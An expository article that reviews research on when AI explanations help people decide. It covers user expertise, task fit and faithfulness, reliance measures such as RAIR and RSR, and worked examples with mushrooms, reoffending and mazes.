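# When AI Explanations Help Users: Expertise, Task Fit and Faithfulness

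## The claim that explanations help only under three conditions

In many settings, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist may see a model's diagnosis beside the scan, or a student may read a chatbot's solution to an exam problem. Developers often add an explanation of why the system gave its answer or why the answer is right. The field that builds and tests these explanations is called explainable AI. Much of its work rests on the hope that people who can see the reasons for advice will accept good advice and reject bad advice.

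Researchers usually test whether explanations help by giving some people only the AI's answer and others the same answer with an explanation. The results are mixed and on the whole disappointing. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles and found that people did only slightly better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reviewed earlier experiments and found many in which explanations made people more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong, and a few in which they clearly helped.

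A common interpretation of this record is that explanations help only when three conditions hold together. The user needs domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject they are deciding about. The explanation needs task fit, meaning it supplies what the user needs for that particular decision, and faithfulness, meaning it accurately reflects what produced the model's output. This claim combines findings from separate lines of work. No single experiment established it, and the researchers disagree with each other on at least one of the three conditions.

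### Where the conditions come from

The expertise condition comes mainly from Wang and Yin (2021), who compared predictions of reoffending, which most people have some intuitions about, with predictions of forest cover, which few do. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject rather than of AI, so a lung specialist who knows nothing about neural networks can still be an expert on pneumonia. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, attribute many of the field's contradictions to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users. They ask researchers to report users' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis separately.

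The idea of task fit comes from cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. People solve a problem better when information is presented in a form that matches the problem, because otherwise they must spend effort translating it. A line graph is better for spotting a trend, for example, and a table for looking up one figure. Fok and Weld made the idea more specific for AI advice. In their theory, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the user verify whether a particular answer is right.

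Fit in this sense depends on both the explanation and the decision it supports. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. If the AI answers a factual question and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer, the reader can check it quickly. If the AI classifies a customer review as positive and highlights the words that most affected its classification, the reader learns what influenced the model but still has to judge the review. Highlighting is more useful in the first case than in the second, so it is not surprising that Haag found no significant difference in benefit between types of explanation considered on their own.

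The faithfulness condition comes from critics of post-hoc explanations, which are generated after the output, either by a separate method or by asking the model again. These explanations only approximate the model and can do so poorly, so users have to judge the explanation as well as the answer. Experimenters can test this concern directly by showing people accurate or inaccurate heatmaps of the same classifier.

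But Fok and Weld, whose theory gives the best statement of task fit, call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to single decisions. People often reach an answer by hunch and justify it afterwards. The justification misreports how they got there, but it can still be useful if it lets a listener check the answer. Conversely, a printout of every numerical weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone check an answer. Fok and Weld do allow that faithful explanations may help a user learn over time what an AI is good at. Their theory also covers part of the expertise condition, because a person must know what a right answer looks like to verify one. Some tasks require years of training for this, while others, such as checking a path through a maze, require almost none.

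### Kinds of explanation

The experiments use very different things under the one word. Take an app that names a mushroom from a photograph, and suppose it answers "field mushroom", an edible species. It could explain itself in at least five ways:

- A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that influenced the output. Here the app would colour the gills and the cap. For a text, it would highlight words.
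- An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the model's data, such as three photographs of field mushrooms that resemble the user's.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the answer: "With white gills, this would have been a death cap."
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language: "The gills are pink and the base of the stem is bare, which points to a field mushroom."
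- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. It might run through several candidate species, consider the death cap and drop it.

These explanations differ in form and in how they are produced. Some models, such as a short formula with one weight per feature, are simple enough that a person can read the explanation directly from the model. For complex models, developers commonly use a post-hoc method that alters the input piece by piece and records how the output changes. A language model can write its rationale after the answer, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the rationale describes the computation that produced the answer.

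A model's reasoning trace can leave out the features that drove its answer, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes, citing work by Turpin and colleagues. The trace may still seem safer because it comes before the answer. Systems may also show users a summary instead of the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) treats traces and summaries as separate kinds of explanation, and its participants responded to them differently.

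### Three meanings of a correct explanation

In studies of explanations, "correct" can mean faithful to the model, factually true, or consistent with the label the model predicted. The mushroom app shows how an explanation can be correct in one sense and incorrect in another. Suppose the photograph shows a death cap, which is deadly. The app answered "field mushroom" because there is a basket in the picture, and most of the edible mushrooms in its training photographs were in baskets. Three possible explanations score as follows.

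| Explanation shown to the user | Faithful to the model? | Factually true? | Consistent with "field mushroom"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a basket in the picture." | Yes | Yes | No, a basket can hold any species |
| "The gills are pink." | No | No | Yes |
| "The gills are white and the stem rises from a cup." | No | Yes | No, this describes a death cap |

The remark about white gills misstates how the model reached its answer and contradicts that answer. It could save the life of a user who knows mushrooms, but to other users it is just a description. Anyone can see that the basket is a bad reason, even without knowing mushrooms. The remark about pink gills is the dangerous one, although a user who looks closely at the photograph may notice that it is wrong.

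So a finding about one kind of correctness does not carry over to the others. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on medical images, rated explanations by how much incorrect information they contained. Explanations improved performance when their correctness matched that of the advice. Performance suffered when correct advice came with an explanation full of mistakes, and correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong advice. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, define an incorrect explanation as one misaligned with the class the model predicted, and place faithfulness under the same broad heading. Of these kinds of correctness, only faithfulness to the model belongs to the three-part claim, so evidence about truth or consistency bears on the claim indirectly at best.

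### Measuring reliance

Asking people how much they trust an AI does not show whether its explanation helped them, because people can rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Reliance means acting on an AI's advice, regardless of how one feels about the AI. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

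A simple tally of followed and rejected advice has a weakness. If a user would have given the AI's answer anyway, their agreement says nothing about what the advice did. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. Each of the three steps (first decision, advice, final decision) can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations; Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, tabulate all eight in a review of 22 studies. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI merely confirms the user's first decision. From the remaining four they build two ratios:

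Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of cases where the user kept their own answer, among cases where the user was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect discrimination would score 1 on each. In the experiment that introduced them, 199 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that the researchers had chosen to be wrong half the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%. RSR went from 71.87% to 69.45%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues read this as a real improvement, because people who merely followed more advice would also have lowered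 their RSR. The evidence is thin, though, because the rise in RAIR barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (56.30% with highlights, 53.94% without).

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer trade-off, from an experiment with 274 people. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature attributions alone, meaning people accepted more good corrections. They also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, meaning people gave up more of their own right answers. A single accuracy figure would not have shown these two effects separately.

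Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note two limitations of the method. Many real decisions involve no independent judgement before the AI's advice arrives, and people who have committed to a first guess may cling to it. Fok and Weld object more fundamentally to judging reliance by how each case turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure. Yet if the AI happens to err, the usual definition still records overreliance. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Their objection is strong against judgements of single cases but has less force against rates over many cases, which still show whether an explanation helped people separate right advice from wrong.

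A stricter standard is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It differs from appropriate reliance, as an example from Fok and Weld shows. An AI is right in only 10% of cases, and its explanations let two people tell perfectly when it is right. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. Both use its advice equally well, and the gap between their scores comes from their own ability.

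### Why a higher score can hide worse judgement

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Each case has only two possible answers, so users who reject wrong advice choose the right answer. Without explanations, users follow 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They make 68 correct decisions by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 78. A persuasive explanation would make them follow more advice, both right and wrong, while an informative one would make them follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

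| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Errors caught, of 20 | Score if the AI is right in 80 | Score if the AI is right in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 10 | 78 | 71 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 80% | 4 | 80 | 65 |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 30% | 14 | 90 | 85 |

With the more accurate AI, the persuasive explanation raises the score by two points, but people catch 4 errors instead of 10. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would report a benefit. When the AI is right in 60 cases, the same explanation lowers the score from 71 to 65, even though people respond to it in the same way.

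If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, an explanation changes the score by *a* times the rise in right advice followed, minus (1 − *a*) times the rise in wrong advice followed. For the persuasive explanation, that is 0.10*a* − 0.30(1 − *a*), which is positive only when *a* exceeds 0.75. The informative explanation improves the score at any accuracy because it leads users to follow more right advice and less wrong advice.

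Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that users who cannot tell right advice from wrong can never be expected to beat an AI that is better than chance, however often they follow it. The highest score they can expect is the AI's own, which they get by following all its advice. In the example, users given the persuasive explanation score 80, the same as if they had accepted all the advice without reading it. Schoeffer and colleagues also define a measure of reliance quality that runs from 0, the worst score possible at a given rate of following advice, to 1, the best. Users score 0.5 on this measure both without an explanation and with the persuasive one, and 0.78 with the informative one.

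RAIR and RSR show the same difference if we know the users' first decisions. Suppose users alone would be right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong, and that they never change their answer when the AI agrees with them. The persuasive explanation then raises RAIR from 40% to 80% but lowers RSR from 62.5% to 25%. The informative explanation also raises RAIR to 80%, but it raises RSR to 87.5%. With it, users get 90 cases right, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 76 for users alone, which is complementary performance.

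Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this separation into their definitions. They count how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and separately measure the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They do this because the usual definition leads to a contradiction. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would apparently gain by following it more. Yet researchers applying the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's errors, and conclude that people follow the AI too much.

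Real data can resemble the persuasive row of the table. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against treating the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

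### What would count against the claim

"Only when" means that each of the three conditions is necessary, so an explanation that fails any one of them will not help. People who cite the claim often also mean that the conditions are jointly sufficient, so an explanation that meets all three will help. Either reading could be true without the other. A weaker possibility is that each condition makes an explanation more likely to help, or makes it help more, without being required. In that case, a high degree of one condition might make up for the lack of another.

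The three conditions are not all necessary if an explanation can help when one of them is absent, and two studies may show this. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who had no idea how to solve a problem did better with explanations than with the solution alone, which suggests that expertise is not necessary. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people who were checking facts only the evidence an AI had gathered improved their performance when the AI was right and did not worsen it when the AI was wrong. They saw no account of the model's reasoning, which suggests that a faithful one is not necessary either. A defender of the claim could answer that a list of evidence is not an explanation, but then the claim would not cover one of the more useful things an AI can show a user.

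To refute the claim that a condition is necessary, a counterexample has to show that, without that condition, explanations help people follow more correct advice without missing correspondingly more errors, or catch more errors without rejecting good advice. A higher score alone is not enough, because persuasion can easily produce it.

The three conditions are not sufficient if knowledgeable users receive a faithful explanation that fits the task and still do no better than with the answer alone. This is harder to establish, because whenever an explanation fails, someone can say that it did not fit the task after all. Fok and Weld's version of task fit avoids this circularity, since a researcher can ask before the experiment whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check than to work out afresh. The three conditions might also be insufficient for ordinary reasons. Users may not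 read the explanation. The outcome may depend partly on chance, as reoffending does, so that no amount of checking could settle the answer in advance. The experts may also catch nearly every error already without help.

Separate experiments on each condition cannot establish whether explanations help only when all three hold. If an explanation helps only when the user is an expert and the explanation is faithful, a team that compares experts with novices using only unfaithful explanations will find no difference, and may conclude that expertise is irrelevant. A team that compares faithful with unfaithful explanations using only novices will also find no difference. Both results are accurate for the groups tested, but neither team gave experts faithful explanations, so both missed the effect. Conversely, if either condition were enough alone, each team would find that its own condition helped,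 and a reader might wrongly infer that users need both. Testing the claim requires varying all three conditions within one experiment. The simplest design has eight groups, covering every combination of expert or novice user, explanation that does or doesn't fit the task, and faithful or unfaithful explanation. Comparing results across experiments is a weak substitute because the tasks, the AI's accuracy and the participants also differ.

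The conditions may interact. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) separates faithfulness to the model from agreement with domain knowledge, and found that laypeople's trust tended to track faithfulness while experts' trust tracked agreement with what they already knew. The results for laypeople were not all statistically significant, and trust is not the same as reliance. But if reliance follows the same pattern, expertise could make users less responsive to faithfulness, which would be a problem for a claim that needs the two to work together.

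Few experiments could show that explanations help only under all three conditions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so expertise hardly varied. Spitzer and colleagues came closest to testing the conditions together, with 136 participants of differing skill at identifying birds, two kinds of explanation, and explanations that were sometimes incorrect. They knew of no earlier study that had examined the correctness of explanations and the user's expertise together. However, they counted an explanation as incorrect if it did not match the predicted species. This tests whether the explanation is consistent with the label, not whether it is faithful to the model.

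## Knowledge of the subject: predicting reoffending and forest cover

The evidence for the expertise condition comes largely from two experiments with lay people. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other experiment, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants in both experiments made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final one.

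Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw one of four types of explanation:

- Feature importance ranks the features by how much they matter to the model overall. It might show that the number of earlier convictions matters most.
- Feature contribution shows how far each feature pushed this particular prediction, such as how much this defendant's age counted against reoffending.
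- Nearest neighbours are a form of example-based explanation.
- A counterfactual might mention that two fewer convictions would have reversed the prediction.

Wang and Yin tested whether each type of explanation achieved three aims. The first was to help people understand the model. At the end, participants guessed what the model would predict for a given profile, picked out its most and least influential features, and said how changing one feature would affect the prediction. The second was to make people aware of the model's uncertainty, so the 32 cases included both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. The third was to help people calibrate their trust. Wang and Yin measured this by how people used the predictions, so their "overtrust" and "undertrust" correspond to overreliance and underreliance.

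*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports very different results for the two tasks. For forest cover, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. For reoffending, feature contribution achieved more of the aims than the other types of explanation did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibration even for reoffending, although researchers often regard them as similar to how people explain decisions to each other.

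In their review of this work in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) report that examples did less than feature-based explanations to improve appropriate reliance. They also list Wang and Yin's paper among those in which feature-based explanations increased overreliance. These explanations could have improved appropriate reliance while increasing overreliance if they led people to accept enough additional correct advice to outweigh the additional errors.

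Wang and Yin later extended the comparison to three experiments, using a simpler and a more complex model. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports the same pattern, and feature contribution explanations kept their advantage with the more complex model.

### Differences between tasks and differences in knowledge

Wang and Yin chose two tasks that people believe they know about to different degrees. Neither version of the study assigned expertise to participants. In a pilot, 83% of participants reported more prior knowledge of reoffending than of forest cover, though some of what they thought they knew may have been wrong. The participants were lay people, so the study does not compare judges or foresters with anyone else.

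The tasks differ in other ways too. Whether a defendant reoffends depends on later events, while the trees in a forest are already there. People also have more moral views about crime than about types of tree. The number of participants may have mattered as well. If Wang and Yin divided people equally among the five conditions, each group had about 156 members for reoffending and 112 for forest cover, so a benefit of the same size would have been harder to detect in the forest task.

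One way to avoid these problems is to keep the task the same and compare cases that people know more or less about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did this with factual claims on which an AI gave verdicts. Familiarity with a claim did not affect how often people agreed with the AI, but it did affect how useful they found the explanations. People with no familiarity rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation, while people who knew something about the claim did not. But participants had full knowledge of a claim only 2.5% of the time, so the study mostly compared knowing nothing with knowing a little.

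### Why an explanation of the model may require knowledge of the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason to expect that knowledge matters. Take a single case *X*, such as one defendant's record, with two possible answers. Their argument uses four terms:

- *f* is the true labelling, so *f*(*X*) is the right answer for the case.
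- *g* is the model, so *g*(*X*) is its prediction.
- *z* indicates an error. *z*(*X*) is 1 if *f*(*X*) and *g*(*X*) differ, and 0 if they agree.
- *H* stands for a person's intuitions about the task, such as the belief that older people reoffend less. These can be mistaken. General abilities, such as telling colours apart, do not count.

An explanation *E* is something a program computes from *g* alone, as feature attributions and counterfactuals usually are. The person guesses *f*(*X*), *g*(*X*) and *z*(*X*), and their understanding improves when those guesses become more accurate.

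When a person cannot see the prediction, the explanation still gives them information about it, because both come from *g*. If a heatmap shows that the model relied mostly on a dog's ears, a viewer can guess that the prediction is "dog". Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve a person's understanding of *g* even if that person has no intuitions about the task. An experiment in *Why not both?* (2023) fits this conclusion. People who saw explanations did better than people who saw only predictions when asked which features mattered to a model and how its output would change with different inputs.

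Now suppose that the person can see the prediction and wants to know whether it is right. The argument has four steps.

1. Anyone with a copy of the model could compute the explanation for themselves. Given *X* and *g*, the explanation therefore adds nothing about the right answer. In symbols, P(*f*(*X*) | *X*, *g*, *E*) = P(*f*(*X*) | *X*, *g*).
2. Chen, Feng and colleagues assume that *g*(*X*) is the best prediction the model can make. If something inside the model pointed to a better answer, the model would already have used it.
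3. A person with no intuitions about the task has no other source of information about *f*. The best they can do is follow the model every time, with or without the explanation, and their expected score is the model's own.
4. With only two possible answers, anyone who knows the prediction and knows whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. So if the explanation cannot improve the person's knowledge of *f*(*X*), it cannot help them detect errors either.

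Such an explanation therefore cannot help a person without relevant intuitions achieve complementary performance. Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles but knows no human language. If the system highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but cannot tell whether the association is a good one.

Intuitions change this because they are information about *f* that did not come from *g*. They can concern relevance (whether a feature should count at all) or mechanism (whether it should count in the direction the model used). For example, race should not count in a prediction of reoffending, and a model that treats more education as a sign of future crime probably has the direction wrong. In both cases, the person's own intuition gives them a reason to doubt what the explanation shows the model did.

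A made-up example shows how the quality of users' intuition affects their accuracy. A model predicts whether 100 defendants will reoffend and is right about 70. The explanations show that 20 of the predictions rested mainly on the court's file number, and only 8 of those were right. If the screen labels the file number "feature 7", users have no reason to treat those 20 cases differently, so their best option is to accept all 100 predictions and get 70 right. A user who sees the real name and knows what a file number is can reverse the 20 predictions, which makes 12 of them right instead of 8 and raises the total to 74.

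Suppose another user wrongly believes that age has nothing to do with reoffending. This user reverses 20 predictions that were based on age, 16 of which were right, and scores 58. The explanation was faithful both times, and whether it helped or harmed the user depended on whether the user's intuition was true.

Chen, Feng and colleagues use a real case of this kind, from research on fake hotel reviews. A classifier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was useful evidence in that dataset because the fake reviews came from crowd workers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and the paper first cites it as an example of a feature that intuition can rule out. Overruling the model for that reason would have led to more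 mistakes, and users who worked out why the word mattered would have learned something about fake reviews.

The argument also implies that explanations can give only limited help to people who know the task perfectly. Anyone who can read can tell whether an article is about sport, so they can see at once when a prediction is wrong. For single decisions, explanations can therefore help people who know something about the task but not the answer. More expertise does not always make explanations more useful, because it also reduces the need for help.

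### Evidence about intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested part of their account with 242 crowd workers. Each participant saw eight profiles listing a person's age and education. Each profile came with a prediction of whether the person earned more than $50,000, and the feature that supposedly drove the prediction was highlighted. The features had their ordinary names for 136 participants. The other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of what they could know about the task.

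People who saw the anonymous features agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the others. This is better evidence about knowledge than comparing reoffending with forest cover, because the task and the predictions stayed the same. But it measures only how often people followed the AI. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment could not show whether explanations helped.

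In a second comparison, Chen, Feng and colleagues looked at the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's prediction matched these beliefs, participants accepted it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age. The predictions were identical, so the difference of about seven points came from the explanation. When the prediction went against their beliefs, participants accepted it at most 25.00% of the time, so whether the prediction fit their beliefs affected acceptance far more than the explanation did.

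The experiment measured how closely people agreed with a constructed model, not how well they judged real incomes. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly confirm their theorems, but it shows that people use beliefs about relevance in the way the theory requires.

Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and identified occupations from short biographies. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the answer, when they saw a feature in the explanation that they thought should not count, or when they recognised a situation that an AI would probably handle badly. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance and did not improve decisions compared with having no AI support. Example-based explanations reduced overreliance, and participants did better with them than either they or the AI did alone.

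These tasks needed no specialist training, so the result shows that the intuition in the theory is distinct from professional expertise. Someone who knows roughly what an accountant does may know enough to question how an accountant's biography was classified. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* found something similar in an experiment where 501 people made decisions about picking mushrooms. Showing people similar examples improved their decisions most, and all types of explanation worked especially well when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. Comparing a mushroom with photographs of others requires good eyesight and attention, but perhaps no knowledge of mycology.

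### Where the argument stops

The theorem applies only to explanations that come entirely from the model. It does not cover the examples in the think-aloud study, which showed the true labels of two similar cases as well as the AI's predictions for them. A label recorded by a person is information about *f* from outside *g*. Someone with no intuitions about the task could see that the AI had misjudged two similar cases and become more cautious about this one. The sources a language model cites can also add outside information. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend something similar, such as reporting that the model is 90% accurate when it relies on the word "Chicago".

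Confidence scores can also help users decide when to seek a second opinion, an option the theorem does not cover. If a user has reason to believe that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, they know that a prediction made with 55% confidence is more likely to be wrong than one made with 99%. If they had to choose one of two answers in each case, they would still do best to follow the model both times, but they could ask for a second opinion on the 55% prediction.

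The theorem also concerns the best a person could do, and real people often do worse. Someone who knows nothing about forests may still reject an accurate model's advice for no good reason. A persuasive explanation could stop them from doing so and raise their score towards the model's, without giving them any insight into its errors. Higher scores among novices would therefore contradict the theorem only if a novice used a model-only explanation to beat the model reliably.

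Finally, the theorem covers one decision at a time. A person who studies many explanations from an accurate model may gradually learn the subject, as someone might learn why "Chicago" appears in fake reviews. The intuitions that make explanations useful can therefore come partly from earlier explanations.

Together, these limits mean that the theoretical argument supports a narrower claim than the expertise condition. For a single decision with an explanation computed only from the model, the user needs some true belief about the task to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but does not need a degree or a job in the field.

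### When knowledge misleads

Wang and Yin compared tasks, but researchers can also change what people know by teaching them. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* did this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. The researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies. They taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species. For the third task, telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, they taught neither group and relied on the doctors' medical training.

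Participants saw heatmaps that highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one. Each heatmap came with a very high or very low faithfulness score. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 for rejection to 2 for recommendation. The researchers had told them that every model was 97% accurate.

| Task and group | Effect of highlighting the relevant area | Effect of a high faithfulness score |
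|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, untaught doctors | −0.10 to 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Butterfly sex, taught students | 1.05 to 1.50 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| X-rays, students | 0.00 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| X-rays, doctors | 1.11 to 1.81 | 0.11 to 0.82 |

Each range gives the average change in the rating under two conditions. Highlighting the relevant area had a statistically significant effect every time for people who knew the task. When the researchers had taught both groups, the effect was significant in both, at between 0.95 and 1.63. A short lesson was enough to produce this effect, which is good evidence that knowledge itself changes how people judge explanations.

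The evidence that people without knowledge of the subject respond to faithfulness is much weaker. Only one of the four effects for the groups who hadn't been taught was significant, and the students barely responded to anything on X-rays. The groups were small, and participants judged models rather than making decisions about patients.

A heatmap that highlighted the right part of the lung made a model look better to the doctors, even when the score indicated that the heatmap misrepresented the model. This is a problem for the expertise condition. In the theory of Chen, Feng and colleagues, users compare the model's reasons with what they know, which they can do only if the explanation shows the model's actual reasons. If the heatmap is unfaithful, its agreement with medical knowledge is no evidence that the model used that knowledge. Fok and Weld could rightly reply that a doctor can still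 examine the highlighted area and check the diagnosis. But recommending the model because of the heatmap is a mistake, and the people with the most knowledge were the most likely to make it. Consistent explanations have also misled bird experts.

### A paradox of expertise in tutoring

Knowledge can also make people reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers. Both groups judged whether a tutor's comment to a student was effective praise, meaning sincere and specific praise for the student's effort. GPT-4 gave verdicts that were right 80% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants also saw written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. Each table cell gives the figure for tutors first, then crowd workers.

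| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Wrong verdicts followed | Right verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | | |
| Verdict only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlights | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% |
| Verdict and both | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% |

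The crowd workers made more correct decisions overall than the tutors, which is the paradox in the paper's subtitle. This was because they followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. With both kinds of explanation, they led by about four points. If the AI had been right in only 60% of cases and everyone had followed its verdicts at the same rates, the lead would have disappeared, with crowd workers at 61.5% correct and tutors at 61.7%.

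Written reasoning reduced underreliance and increased overreliance, as one would expect of a persuasive explanation. Neither reasoning nor highlights significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed people down. People spent about six or seven seconds on a case with the verdict alone, and between 10 and 13 with an explanation. No group's average accuracy matched the 80% that the AI achieved by itself.

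However, this experiment probably did not compare experts with novices, because the tutors did no better than the crowd workers without AI. Everyone had completed a short training module on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. Without seeing the AI's verdict, both groups made mistakes on about half of the cases that the AI got wrong. The tutors may have been more confident in their judgement without judging any better, which would explain why they overrode the AI more often and gained so little from doing so.

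*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) separates these possibilities by treating perceived expertise as its own variable, which doesn't imply that people hold a qualification. According to its summary of earlier research, experts tend to reject good advice and novices tend to accept bad advice. The distinction between perceived expertise and qualifications matters for Wang and Yin's results too, since their pilot also measured perceived knowledge.

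People with demonstrated skill can also rely too little on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied experts in competitive question answering and found that they missed useful help from an AI in 3.9% of opportunities, while it misled them in 1.7%. Both rates are low, so these experts used the AI fairly well. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, found that people with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's advice on every behavioural measure. The more expert participants nevertheless gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust, so predicting behaviour from a trust questionnaire would have given the opposite result.

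### Knowledge of AI

Familiarity with AI is different from domain expertise, and in their opening survey Wang and Yin asked separately about familiarity with the task, technical literacy and knowledge of algorithms. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* shows why separate questions are useful. Its lay group for the X-ray task consisted of computer science students, who probably found a numerical faithfulness score easier to interpret than most lay people would. The butterfly task helps to separate the two kinds of knowledge because the doctors were the ones who lacked subject knowledge there.

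Knowing about AI does not seem to make up for an explanation that does little to help people decide. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' think-aloud study, 73% of participants used AI tools often or considered themselves experts in them, but feature-based explanations still increased participants' overreliance. The researchers found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds, though with 26 people they could have detected only a large one.

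## Fit between explanation and task: mazes and decisions of varying difficulty

Mazes need no specialist knowledge, so researchers can change the explanation or the task's difficulty while people's knowledge stays the same. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to find out why explanations had so often failed to help people catch an AI's errors. They suspected that checking an explanation had usually taken about as much effort as doing the task, so people didn't bother to check. They tested this in five studies with 731 online workers.

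### The effort of checking and the effort of solving

Their model comes from behavioural economics and treats overreliance as the result of a choice, often an unconscious one. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the answer. The choice depends on how the effort of engaging compares with the reward for being right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues set out the model in words, but a simple version in symbols makes it easier to see when an explanation should matter:

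- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right.
- *b* is what a right answer is worth to the user.
- *s* is the effort of solving the task alone, in the same units as *b*.
- *c* is the effort of checking the AI's answer with the help of the explanation.

If solving and checking always lead to the right answer, a user who follows the AI unchecked gains *ab* on average, and one who checks gains *b* − *c*. Checking is therefore better when *c* < (1 − *a*)*b*. Similarly, solving alone is better than following the AI unchecked when *s* < (1 − *a*)*b*. So an explanation can stop a user from accepting the AI's answer unchecked only when (1 − *a*)*b* is between *c* and *s*, where checking is worth the effort but solving alone is not.

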